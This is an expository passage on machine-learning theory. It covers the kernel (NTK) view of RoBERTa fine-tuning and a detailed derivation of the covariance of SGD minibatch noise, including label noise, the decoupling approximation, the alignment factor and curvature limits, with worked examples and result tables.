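"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" says that training shows kernel behaviour if the change in the output is close to its first-order expansion and the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning. It proves that both properties hold in the limit of large width if a wide enough pretrained model solves the task before any fine-tuning. Whether a language model meets this condition depends on how one poses the task. To classify a film review, one can append "It was" and a blank, and compare the probabilities that the model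 gives to "great" and "terrible". One can instead attach a new output layer, but that layer has not been trained on the task at the start.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Kernel regression with K computed at the pretrained weights did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those also showed kernel behaviour. The table gives test accuracy (%) on some of these tasks, with 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent.

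| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Film review sentiment (MR) | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

As the theory predicts, the wording of the task affected how closely kernel regression matched fine-tuning. On some tasks the gap between them was up to 16 percentage points with a new output layer but only 3 with a prompt. The kernel did badly on the question-type task, where the prompt was just a colon. For sentence pairs, putting "Maybe" between the two sentences often produced ungrammatical text.

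Malladi and colleagues used lenient thresholds, which they say they chose by hand for ease of presentation. They counted a task as linear if the first-order expansion recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Good kernel regression also did not guarantee that fine-tuning was linear, since the kernel did well on the news task even though the best learning rate for fine-tuning with Adam was too large for linear dynamics.

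Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that linearity does not always hold in fine-tuning and try to enforce it. They add the weight decay penalty (γ/2)|θ − θ₀|², where θ₀ is the pretrained parameters. The penalty caps how far the parameters can move from θ₀. Without it, their bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time. They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains a low-rank change to each selected weight matrix and keeps the original weights fixed. The output gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart.

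| Penalty γ | Distance moved, CoLA | Output gap, CoLA | Accuracy, CoLA | Distance moved, SST-2 | Output gap, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

The CoLA task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Accuracy hardly changed with penalties up to 10, so the model's parameters did not need to move far to learn either task. The evidence that the model became linear is weaker. On SST-2 a penalty of 10 cut the distance by a factor of 7.5 but the output gap by only 17%, and a penalty of 1 increased the gap. If the gap came entirely from second-order terms in the parameter movement, it should have shrunk about fiftyfold. So either something else also separates the two models, or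 the remaining movement lies in directions of unusually high curvature. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also trained with AdamW and cross-entropy, whereas their theorems cover gradient descent and squared loss.

Some fine-tuning methods now build on the linear approximation. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses it to design low-rank updates, and *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) uses it to combine models fine-tuned on different tasks. The second paper also states that the approximation often fails for finite-width networks outside fine-tuning. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) builds on an extension of the infinite-width theory to networks that start from trained weights. The direct tests described here used models of about 125 million parameters and short classification tasks, so they provide little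 evidence about long fine-tuning runs of much larger models.

### A local tool or a theory of learning

On a favourable reading, this evidence shows that linearising the network with J at a suitable point predicts its later training well, even if J has changed since initialisation. Freezing J after a fraction of training loses little accuracy, and fine-tuning on a well-posed task is often close to linear. Data attribution methods such as TRAK rely on the same linear approximation.

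A sceptic would say that the linearised model leaves unexplained what most needs explaining, because it takes as given the kernel that ordinary training produces and does not predict it. Kaplan and colleagues got an error about ten times larger with the kernel at initialisation than with the trained one. Beaglehole and colleagues cite a series of results in which neural networks rely on feature changes that kernel approximations lack. Some of these prove that networks trained with SGD need fewer examples than kernel methods on certain problems. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* describes one such case, modular addition, where the early kernel regime can be sample-inefficient and solutions that rely on learned features generalise from fewer examples.

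These readings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different choices of θ₀, and the experiments of Fort and colleagues support each of them at a different stage of the same training run. There is still disagreement about whether the infinite-width theory describes networks in use. The measurements are evidence against it, since K changes most in the period when useful features appear. Greater width would not necessarily make the theory accurate either. Seleznova shows that in deep fully connected networks, K may stay constant during training only for some scales of the initial weights, those in what she calls the ordered phase.

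One compromise is to keep the second-order term. A quadratic model fixes the H_i instead of J, so J changes in proportion to the parameter movement and all derivatives above the second are zero. This model is exact for the running example. Ziyin and colleagues cite recent work arguing that quadratic models remain quantitatively accurate even for large language models.

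## The covariance of minibatch noise, written with the Jacobian

The gradient noise is the difference between a random batch's gradient and the full gradient Jᵀr/n, which the previous sections mostly followed. The noise averages to zero, so we describe its size and direction by its covariance, a p by p matrix. For squared loss, this matrix depends only on J and r.

### The formula for one example

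If SGD draws example i, its gradient is r_i g_i. The covariance of a random vector is the average of its outer product with itself, minus the outer product of its mean with itself. For one example drawn uniformly from the training set, this gives

Σ = (r_1² g_1g_1ᵀ + … + r_n² g_ng_nᵀ)/n − ∇L∇Lᵀ

Σ = Jᵀ diag(r²) J/n − Jᵀ r rᵀ J/n²,

where diag(r²) is the n by n diagonal matrix of squared residuals. Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, writes the formula this way. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, give a general version for any loss that is an average over examples, with the gradient of each example's loss in place of r_i g_i. For any direction v of length 1 in parameter space, vᵀΣv is the variance across examples of the slope of their losses along v.

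In the running example, the two gradients are (−2, −2, −2) and (0, 0, −1), with mean (−1, −1, −1.5). They differ from the mean by (−1, −1, −0.5) and (1, 1, 0.5), so Σ is one quarter of the outer product of (−2, −2, −1) with itself:

Σ = [[1, 1, 0.5], [1, 1, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5, 0.25]].

Its trace, the total variance over all parameters, is 2.25.

The term Jᵀr rᵀJ/n² equals ∇L∇Lᵀ at any n, because Jᵀr is a sum over n examples. Arpit drops the term for large n because of the factor 1/n², but this argument doesn't work in general. In the running example, copying the two training examples a thousand times would leave Σ unchanged, and dropping the term would raise the total variance from 2.25 to 6.5. The approximation is safe near a minimum, where the full gradient is small, and Arpit uses it there.

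We can also write Σ = JᵀCJ, where C = diag(r²)/n − r rᵀ/n² depends only on the residuals. In output space, the covariance of the noise is

JΣJᵀ = KCK.

In the example, this matrix is ¼ [[25, 5], [5, 1]]. We can check this with one SGD step, using η = 0.1 and a batch of one. To first order, drawing x = 1 raises the outputs by 0.6 and 0.2, and drawing x = 0 raises both by 0.1. The average is the full-batch change of 0.35 and 0.15, and the deviations from it are ±0.25 and ±0.05. Their covariance is η² times the matrix above. The two outputs always deviate in the same direction because they share the offset c.

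### Batches with and without replacement

If SGD draws B examples with replacement, the draws are independent and the covariance of their average gradient is Σ/B. The noise does not vanish even when B = n, as *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) points out. In the running example, a batch of two contains the same example twice half the time, and the covariance of its average gradient is Σ/2.

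Without replacement, the draws are negatively correlated, because drawing one example rules it out for the rest of the batch. Let A be the covariance between two different draws. The sum of all n draws is the same in any order, so its covariance is zero:

nΣ + n(n − 1)A = 0, which gives A = −Σ/(n − 1).

For a batch of B, the covariance of the average is then

(BΣ + B(B − 1)A)/B² = (Σ/B) · (n − B)/(n − 1).

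*On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2017) proves an equivalent formula, in which the noise covariance is (1/B − 1/n) times the sample covariance of the gradients. The two formulas look different because the sample covariance divides by n − 1 instead of n.

The correction factor (n − B)/(n − 1) is close to 1 for typical batch sizes. With n = 50,000 and B = 128, it is 0.997. It falls to about one half at B = 25,000 and to zero at B = n, where SGD becomes full-batch gradient descent.

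Training code usually shuffles the dataset and works through it in order, so every example appears once per epoch. The formula for sampling without replacement still holds for any single batch at fixed parameters, but the noise in different batches of an epoch is negatively correlated. If the parameters did not move and the batches had equal sizes, the noise would add up to zero over the epoch.

### Directions without noise

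The gradient of every batch is a linear combination of the rows of J, so the noise lies in their span. The n deviations r_i g_i − ∇L sum to zero, so the rank of Σ is at most n − 1. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with 11 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the noise at any fixed parameter values spans at most 49,999 dimensions, or 0.45% of the total. In a real network, J changes during training, so the span moves and the noise can reach other directions.

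In the running example, the noise covariance has rank 1, although J has rank 2. There is no noise along (1, −1, 0), because raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes neither output to first order. There is also no noise along (1, 0, −2). This direction changes both outputs, but both examples' losses rise at rate 2 along it, so every batch gives the same slope.

Like gradient flow, SGD on a linearised network moves the parameters only along linear combinations of the rows of J. If SGD converges to an exact fit, it therefore reaches the same one as gradient flow, which is the exact fit closest to the initial parameters in Euclidean distance.

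The limit on the rank also matters for theories of how SGD leaves saddle points and local minima. Hu and colleagues estimate that, at a small learning rate η, SGD escapes a saddle point in a number of steps almost linear in 1/η. Their analysis assumes noise in every direction, with the smallest eigenvalue of its covariance above some positive number. Minibatch noise cannot satisfy this assumption when p is at least n, because Σ then has zero eigenvalues. SGD may still escape quickly if the noise has a component along a direction of negative curvature, but this has to be checked separately.

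Σ is usually too large to store, but we can compute its nonzero eigenvalues from K and the residuals. They are the nonzero eigenvalues of the n by n matrix with entries r_i r_j K_ij, after subtracting the row and column means, adding back the overall mean and dividing by n. In the example, the matrix [[12, 2], [2, 1]] becomes [[1.125, −1.125], [−1.125, 1.125]], whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 2.25.

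For larger networks, *DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2026) estimates the leading eigenvectors of Σ from the per-example gradients in each batch, stores only those few, and removes their directions from the gradient before each step. Removing them eliminated most of the gradient's length without harming training, which suggests that the largest component of a small-batch gradient is often noise in a few directions that contribute little to lowering the loss.

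### Dependence on the residuals

Σ is quadratic in the residuals, so halving all of them divides it by four. Σ therefore changes during training even if J is fixed. The table gives the covariance that the gradient would have with a batch size of one, at points along the gradient flow path of the linearised running example.

| Time | Residuals (x = 1, x = 0) | Direction of the noise (a, b, c) | Total variance |
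|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2, −1 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 2.25 |
| 1 | −0.33, −0.26 | (0.70, 0.70, 0.14) | 0.055 |
| 2.49 | 0, −0.083 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 0.014, −0.034 | (0.27, 0.27, 0.93) | 0.0007 |

The direction of the noise changes as well as its size. At t = 2.49 the output at x = 1 passes its target, so only the example at x = 0 contributes, and its gradient involves only the offset c.

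At interpolation all the residuals are zero, and so is Σ. Ziyin and colleagues prove this for any differentiable, non-negative loss. If the average loss is zero, every example's loss is at its minimum, so every example's gradient is zero. SGD that reaches such a point stays there at any batch size and learning rate, but reaching it also requires training to be stable. For strongly convex problems with smooth losses, *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) notes that SGD with a small enough constant learning rate converges geometrically if the noise at the solution is zero. If a little noise remains there, the error stops falling at a small positive level.

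At other minima, the gradients of the individual examples average to zero but are not all zero. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2023) distinguishes these from minima where every example's gradient is zero. Suppose both training examples had the input x = 0, with targets 1 and −1. The best output is 0, with residuals −1 and 1. The gradients (0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1) cancel, but a batch of one still gives c a gradient of −1 or 1 at random, with variance 1.

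Weight decay has a similar effect even when the network could fit every target, because it keeps the residuals away from zero. With the penalty (γ/2)|δ|² and γ = 1, the linearised example settles at residuals of −0.71 and −0.43. The penalty's gradient is the same for every batch, so it adds no noise, but the total variance from the data is still 0.28. Ziyin and colleagues derive the covariance for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, exact labels and weight decay. They find a rank-one term that occurs only with weight decay and comes from the mismatch between the penalty and the minimum of the original loss.

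### Points where the Jacobian is zero

Since Σ = JᵀCJ, the noise also vanishes wherever J is zero, however large the residuals are. In the running example without its offset, f(x) = abx, J is zero at a = b = 0, so every batch has a zero gradient there. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign. SGD started there never moves. With the offset included, SGD would train c and leave a and b at zero.

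Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, analyse training between such points. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinearity. They train it to reproduce a fixed teacher matrix, using fresh Gaussian inputs at every step. From small initial weights, the network learns the teacher's singular values one after another, largest first. Between one and the next, it stays near a saddle and the loss barely changes.

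Let s be one of the teacher's singular values and w the network's current value for the same pattern. Corlouer and colleagues treat SGD as a continuous random process. They also assume that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the teacher's singular vectors. With L layers, the noise then adds variance to w at the rate

(η/B) L² · 2(s − w)² · w^(4(L−1)/L).

The factor (s − w)² comes from the residuals, and the power of w comes from the Jacobian. The rate is zero before the network starts to learn the pattern (w = 0) and after it finishes (w = s). It peaks at w = s/2 for two layers and at w = 0.6s for four.

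They tested this on networks with 12 by 12 weight matrices and a teacher with singular values 1, 0.7 and 0.4. The measured noise along each pattern peaked before the network had fully learned it, even though the weights were not perfectly balanced or aligned. SGD learned the patterns in the same order as gradient descent, but more slowly. The noise therefore seems to track the progress of learning here without changing what the network learns. This may not hold in nonlinear networks, which they leave to future work.

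They also express the noise along each pattern through the NTK of each layer, much like KCK above. In the lazy regime K is fixed, so the output noise changes only with the error. When the network learns features, the noise also changes with K.

### Several outputs and cross-entropy

For a network with m outputs, let J_i be the m by p block of J for example i, and r_i its m residuals. The gradient for the example is J_iᵀr_i, and

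Σ = (J_1ᵀr_1r_1ᵀJ_1 + … + J_nᵀr_nr_nᵀJ_n)/n − ∇L∇Lᵀ.

In the stacked form, each entry of diag(r²) becomes an m by m block r_i r_iᵀ. The block's off-diagonal entries matter because errors on two outputs of the same example can reinforce or cancel each other. The rank of Σ is still at most n − 1, since each example contributes one loss gradient however many outputs it has.

For other losses, only r_i changes. It is then the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the outputs. Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, call the negative of this derivative a generalised residual. For cross-entropy, as Nicolas and colleagues write it, r_i is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, then r_i = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

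These entries always add up to zero, so the gradient has no noise along parameter directions that raise all the class scores equally. Cross-entropy noise shrinks as the classifier becomes confident in the correct labels, but it never vanishes because the predicted probabilities never reach 0 or 1.

A few badly fitted examples can supply most of the noise. Suppose that in a two-class problem, 99% of the examples have residuals r_i of size 0.01 and the other 1%, perhaps mislabelled, have residuals near 1. If all the gradient vectors g_i have similar lengths, the 1% account for about 99% of the average of r_i²|g_i|².

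Li and Huang also study noise in the kernel of a network's last-layer activations instead of in its parameters. For any convex loss with m outputs, they find the covariance of this noise has rank at most proportional to m, regardless of the network's width. This bound is much lower than n − 1 when there are few classes, but it applies to a model with a linear output layer in which the activations evolve freely.

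### Fresh noise in the labels

Suppose that each time SGD draws example i, we add a new random number ε with mean zero and variance s² to its target. The gradient becomes (r_i − ε)g_i. Its average is unchanged, and since the average of (r_i − ε)² is r_i² + s², the covariance for one example becomes

Σ + s²JᵀJ/n = Σ + s²G.

At interpolation Σ vanishes but s²G does not, so the covariance is exactly proportional to the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, credit this result to three earlier papers on SGD with label noise. The covariance of ordinary minibatch noise is often approximated the same way, with 2L in place of s², but *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) finds that this covariance is not linearly related to the curvature.

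With s = 0.5 in the linearised running example, label noise adds 0.5 to the total variance throughout training. By t = 1, this is about 90% of the total. Label noise also raises the rank of the noise covariance from 1 to 2, because s²G has the same rank as J, which is 2.

Drawing without replacement reduces only the part that comes from sampling. The label errors are independent for each example, so the covariance for a batch is

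(Σ/B) · (n − B)/(n − 1) + s²G/B.

Full-batch training with fresh label noise therefore still has gradient noise with covariance s²G/n. Where J is zero, G is zero too, so label noise cannot move SGD off the saddle of f(x) = abx either. In the two-layer linear networks of Corlouer and colleagues, label noise with a standard deviation above half the teacher's singular value for a pattern removes the peak in gradient noise along that pattern, and the gradient noise instead keeps growing as the network learns the pattern.

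If the label errors are instead fixed, a network with enough parameters can fit the wrong targets exactly, and Σ is then zero, as at any other interpolating solution. If there is so much data that no example recurs, the network cannot memorise the errors, and they act as fresh noise. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin et al.) shows this for linear regression with an unlimited supply of Gaussian inputs. The covariance contains a term σ²A/B, where σ² is the variance of the label errors and A is the covariance of the inputs, which is G for a linear model. The remaining terms shrink as the parameters approach the true ones.

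## Approximating the noise covariance by the curvature of the loss

The exact covariance Σ is hard to use in a theory of training because it depends on every example's residual and gradient vector, which change at every step. Near a minimum, the noise scatters the parameters and the curvature of the loss pulls them back. If Σ were a multiple of the Gauss-Newton matrix G, the noise and the curvature would share eigenvectors, and the motion would split into separate one-dimensional problems, as it does for gradient flow on a linearised network.

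Many analyses assume that Σ is a constant times the Hessian. As Ziyin and colleagues point out, this fails at interpolation, where the noise vanishes but the Hessian generally does not. A better approximation to Σ has to shrink with the loss.

### The decoupling approximation

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive such a formula for squared loss. They start from the exact covariance and drop the mean-gradient term ∇L∇Lᵀ, which is small near a minimum. This leaves the average of r_i² g_ig_iᵀ over the examples. They then assume that the squared residuals r_i² are uncorrelated with the matrices g_ig_iᵀ, so that the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The average of r_i² is 2L and the average of g_ig_iᵀ is G, which gives the decoupling approximation:

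Σ ≈ 2L G.

Mori and colleagues expect the residuals and gradient vectors to be unrelated in large networks, where the g_i behave like random vectors. Near a minimum, they also replace G with the Hessian, because the part of the Hessian that G leaves out contributes little to its largest eigenvalues.

In the running example, the mean squared residual 2L is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The table shows how each step of the derivation affects the variance of the gradient.

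| Covariance | Variance for a (same for b) | Variance for c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Σ | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Without the mean gradient | 2 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 2L G | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |

Dropping the mean gradient almost triples the total. Treating the residuals as unrelated to the gradient vectors then lowers it, because the example with the larger residual, x = 1, also has the longer gradient vector. The two errors partly cancel, but the approximation still makes the variance for c ten times too large, because it counts the mean of the two examples' gradients for c, −2 and −1, as noise.

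### Escaping from a minimum

Mori and colleagues used the approximation to calculate how fast SGD leaves a local minimum. A particle subject to thermal noise escapes from an energy well at a rate that falls exponentially with the height of the barrier. The same law would hold for SGD if its noise had constant strength. But if the noise is proportional to the loss, it is weak near the minimum and grows as the parameters move to higher loss.

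To handle this, Mori and colleagues treat SGD as a continuous random process and measure time with a clock that runs at a rate proportional to the current loss. On this clock the noise has constant strength, and the parameters descend the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. The escape rate therefore depends on the ratio of the loss at the lowest pass out of the valley, L_pass, to the loss at the minimum, L_min:

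rate ∝ (L_pass/L_min)^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − d/2).

Here h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, and d is the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. SGD escapes faster from minima with a large h or a large d, so it should tend to settle where few directions have high curvature. If L_min is zero, there is no noise, so the escape rate is zero.

Mori and colleagues tested this formula on a network with ten hidden units that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained it until its loss levelled off near 0.035, then continued at a batch size of 10 with several learning rates. They measured how long the loss took to exceed a threshold, averaged over 100 runs. The time grew as a power of the ratio of the threshold to the starting loss, and the exponents matched the formula with h = 95.6 and d = 9. They took h from the largest eigenvalue, but the spectrum only showed that d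 was about 10, so 9 was partly fitted. With these numbers and η = 0.01, the exponent is 7.0, and a pass at twice the minimum loss slows escape by a factor of about 125. Doubling the learning rate reduces the exponent to 1.7 and the factor to 3.3.

They also tested the decoupling assumption on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. At initialisation and after 50 and 500 epochs, 2L G had nearly the same distribution of eigenvalues as the matrix it replaces, apart from extremely small ones. This is a weak test, because two matrices can have the same eigenvalues and completely different eigenvectors. The test also leaves out the mean gradient. In larger networks, the total noise variance was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on. This is compatible with the approximation, because the trace of G also changes early in training.

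### The alignment factor

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, do not assume that the whole matrix Σ equals 2L G. They need only one number to be right, the amount by which noise raises the loss. On a linearised network, the noise in one SGD step raises the expected loss after the step by η² Tr(ΣG)/(2B). Under the decoupling approximation Tr(ΣG) would be 2L|G|², where |G|² is the sum of the squared entries of G. The alignment factor is the ratio of the true value to this prediction:

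μ = Tr(ΣG)/(2L|G|²).

In the example, Tr(ΣG) = 3.25 and |G|² = 3, so μ = 3.25/7.5 = 0.43. We can check this with a step at η = 0.1 and a batch of one on the linearised network. The loss falls to 0.65 if we draw x = 1 and to 1.105 if we draw x = 0, for an average of 0.8775. The full-batch step gives 0.86125. The noise adds 0.01625 to the average loss, whereas the decoupling approximation predicts an increase of 0.0375.

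Wu and colleagues split μ into a factor for direction, which is 1 if Σ is a multiple of G, and a factor for size. Here the factors are 0.83 and 0.52, so the noise mostly points along high-curvature directions but is only about half as large as predicted.

If we leave out the mean gradient, Tr(ΣG) becomes 10.5 and the alignment factor rises to 1.4. To see why this is above 1, let c_i = g_iᵀGg_i, which is the average of K_ij² over the training examples j. It measures the length of g_i with more weight on directions of high curvature. In the example, c_i is 5 for x = 1 and 1 for x = 0. The plain average of the c_i is always |G|², here 3. Without the mean gradient, the alignment factor is the average of the c_i weighted by the squared residuals, divided by the plain average:

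(4 × 5 + 1 × 1)/5 = 4.2, and 4.2/3 = 1.4.

It exceeds 1 because the example with the larger error also has the larger c_i.

This form also bounds the alignment factor from below. Without the mean gradient, the factor is at least the smallest c_i divided by their average, whatever the residuals are, because a weighted average cannot be smaller than its smallest entry. In the example this bound is 1/3. If all the c_i were equal, the factor would be exactly 1, even if a few examples had most of the error. This matters because Wu and colleagues found that the errors of individual examples are never close to uniform in practice, while the c_i are much more uniform. In all four types of model they trained, the ratio of the smallest c_i to the average stayed above a positive constant throughout training.

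### The contribution of the mean gradient

The mean gradient lowers the alignment factor μ in the example by 0.97, from 1.4 to 0.43. This reduction is the average of the squared eigenvalues of G, weighted by the share of the squared residual along each pattern, divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It is close to its maximum at the start of training because the fast pattern holds 99.5% of the squared residual and accounts for 97% of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The reduction also depends on the signs of the residuals. If the residual at x = 0 were +1 instead of −1, the two gradients would partly cancel, and μ would be 0.97.

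The fast pattern decays first, so the mean gradient matters less over time. On the linearised path at t = 5, the alignment factor is 0.52 without the mean gradient and 0.49 with it. The factor is now below 1 for a different reason: most of the remaining error is on x = 0, the example with the shorter gradient vector.

For models that compute linear functions of Gaussian inputs, including linear networks of any depth, Wu and colleagues find an exact result. With unlimited data and exact labels,

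Σ = 2L G + ∇L∇Lᵀ.

The mean gradient now appears with a plus sign, because examples with large inputs tend to have both large residuals and long gradient vectors. The alignment factor is therefore at least 1 everywhere in parameter space, for any number of parameters.

The evidence for other networks is experimental. The direction factor stayed close to 1 during training in the small models that Wu and colleagues tested. In a convolutional network, μ at the end of training fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. μ was also clearly positive for VGG-19 and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

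### A limit on the curvature of minima

A lower bound on μ limits how sharp a minimum SGD can stay at. Suppose that θ* fits every training example, and linearise the network there. The Hessian H at θ* equals G, because the residuals are zero. After one step from a nearby point, the expected loss is the loss that a full-batch step would leave plus the contribution of the noise. The full-batch part cannot be negative, so

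expected new loss ≥ η² Tr(ΣG)/(2B) = (η²μ|H|²/B) L.

If μ is at least μ_0 at every nearby point and η²μ_0|H|²/B is above 1, the expected loss grows by at least that factor at every step. SGD can therefore stay near θ* only if

|H| ≤ √(B/μ_0)/η,

where |H| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

Full-batch gradient descent only requires the largest eigenvalue to be at most 2/η, so any number of eigenvalues could be that large. With μ_0 = 1 and a batch size of 100, SGD limits the Frobenius norm to 10/η, which allows at most 25 eigenvalues of size 2/η. SGD with small batches must therefore settle in minima that have low curvature overall, not only in their sharpest direction.

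The argument depends on both the size and the direction of the noise. Because the noise grows with the loss, any increase in the loss produces more noise, and the loss grows exponentially. Wu and colleagues prove that if full-batch training is stable, noise of bounded size would raise the loss at most linearly with time. Direction matters because noise along flat directions hardly changes the loss. If the same total variance were spread evenly over all p parameters, the limit would become Tr(H) ≤ √(pB)/η, which is weaker for larger models.

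To test the escape, Wu and colleagues trained several models almost to convergence with full-batch gradient descent, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. The minimum was stable for full-batch steps, so only the noise could drive the parameters away. In all the small models they examined, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. They also found that the Frobenius norms of VGG networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 stayed below the limit, and were close to it for VGG-16 and VGG-19.

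The limit can also be very loose, because it ignores the full-batch part of the step and uses the smallest value of μ. At the flattest exact fit of the running example, a = b = √2 and c = 1, |H| is 2.65 and μ can be as low as 0.02, depending on the residuals. With a batch of one, the limit on the learning rate is then 2.6, but full-batch training is unstable above 0.76. Combining the two parts of the step gives sharper conditions, which involve the NTK.

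### Finite data and single directions

The exact result for linear functions assumes unlimited data. Wang and Wu prove bounds on the alignment factor without the mean gradient for a finite number of Gaussian inputs. For linear regression, the factor is close to 1 at every parameter value if the number of examples n is large enough and the effective input dimension exceeds a multiple of log n. For multilayer linear models with d input dimensions, about d² examples are enough for the bounds to hold, regardless of the number of parameters.

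They also cover two-layer networks with fixed output weights, if the slope of the nonlinearity lies between two positive numbers α and β. The factor then lies roughly between α²/β² and β²/α². For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.5 on negative inputs, the range is 0.25 to 4. For an ordinary ReLU the smallest slope is zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound, although the factor was close to 1 when they measured it in small ReLU networks.

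An alignment factor near 1 does not imply that the noise matches the curvature in every direction, because errors in different directions can cancel. Wang and Wu therefore define a second measure for a single direction v, the mean of (r_i g_i·v)² divided by 2L vᵀGv. This equals the average of the squared residuals weighted by (g_i·v)², divided by their unweighted average. The measure therefore depends on which examples' outputs change when the parameters move along v.

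In the running example the squared residuals are 4 and 1, with mean 2.5, so the measure lies between 0.4 and 1.6 in every direction with nonzero curvature. It reaches 1.6 along b, which affects only the output at x = 1, and 0.4 along (1, 0, −1), which affects only the output at x = 0. These values do not include the mean gradient. If we include it, there is no noise along (1, 0, −2), although the curvature there is 0.5.

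For Gaussian inputs and linear functions, Wang and Wu prove that about d² examples are enough to bound this measure in all directions at once. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, the measure varied moderately between eigenvectors of G. In a 38-layer ResNet and VGG-13, noise still increased with curvature, but the ratio between them varied much more.

Directional alignment also predicts how SGD leaves a sharp minimum. Each step adds noise variance proportional to λ_k along the eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_k, and a given displacement in that direction raises the loss in proportion to λ_k. The noise therefore adds loss in each direction roughly in proportion to λ_k². If many eigenvalues are moderately large, most of the added loss comes from directions other than the sharpest, whereas full-batch gradient descent escapes almost entirely along the sharpest direction. Wang and Wu saw this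 difference in VGG-19 and a 110-layer ResNet. In a two-parameter model, they showed that repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate moved SGD along a valley of minima towards flatter ones, while full-batch training only oscillated across it.

### Different noise at different minima

Wang and Wu say that the decoupling formula for the whole matrix "can be neither theoretically justified nor empirically verified". Ziyin and colleagues are less critical, but they show that one formula does not fit every kind of minimum. They derive separate approximations for three cases, which hold when the batch is not too small and the loss at the minimum is low.

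At a minimum with some remaining loss and no weight decay, they recover the decoupling approximation, with the Hessian in place of G.

With weight decay of strength γ, the approximation to the noise covariance becomes 2L H minus the rank-one matrix γ²θθᵀ, the mean-gradient term that Mori and colleagues drop.

At a minimum with zero loss, there is noise only while the parameters are away from the minimum. If S is the covariance of their displacement, the average covariance of the noise for one example is

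(Tr(HS) I − HS)H.

Here Tr(HS) is twice the average loss that the displacement causes, so the formula is again 2L H minus a mean-gradient term.

These approximations assume that every example's loss is close to the average, which conflicts with the very uneven errors that Wu and colleagues measured. Ziyin and colleagues note that the decoupling assumption can be used instead. In the running example with a penalty of strength 1 on the distance from the starting point, the total noise variance is 0.28. The decoupling approximation predicts 0.69, and subtracting the mean-gradient term lowers this to 0.11. The correction therefore has the right sign, but it does not remove the error from treating the residuals as unrelated to the gradient vectors.

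### A power law instead of proportionality

*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* argues from units that Σ cannot be a fixed multiple of the Hessian. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies every gradient by 10 and Σ by 100, but the Hessian only by 10. This argument does not rule out 2L G, because the factor 2L also scales with the loss.

The paper's alternative uses the Hessians of the individual examples. Replacing one example with a similar one changes the gradient in nearly the same way as a small change in the weights, so the change in the gradient is approximately the example's Hessian times that weight change. If the weight changes are equally large in all directions, Σ is proportional to the average of the squared example Hessians, whereas the full Hessian is the average of the example Hessians themselves.

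Let Σ_ii and H_ii be the noise variance and the curvature along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian. The paper fits a power law,

Σ_ii ∝ H_ii^z.

If no example has negative curvature, the average squared curvature is at least the square of the average curvature and at most the average curvature times the largest curvature of any example. Therefore z lies between 1 and 2. The table gives the fitted exponents for ten-class problems, each for a single fully connected layer.

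| Network and data | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

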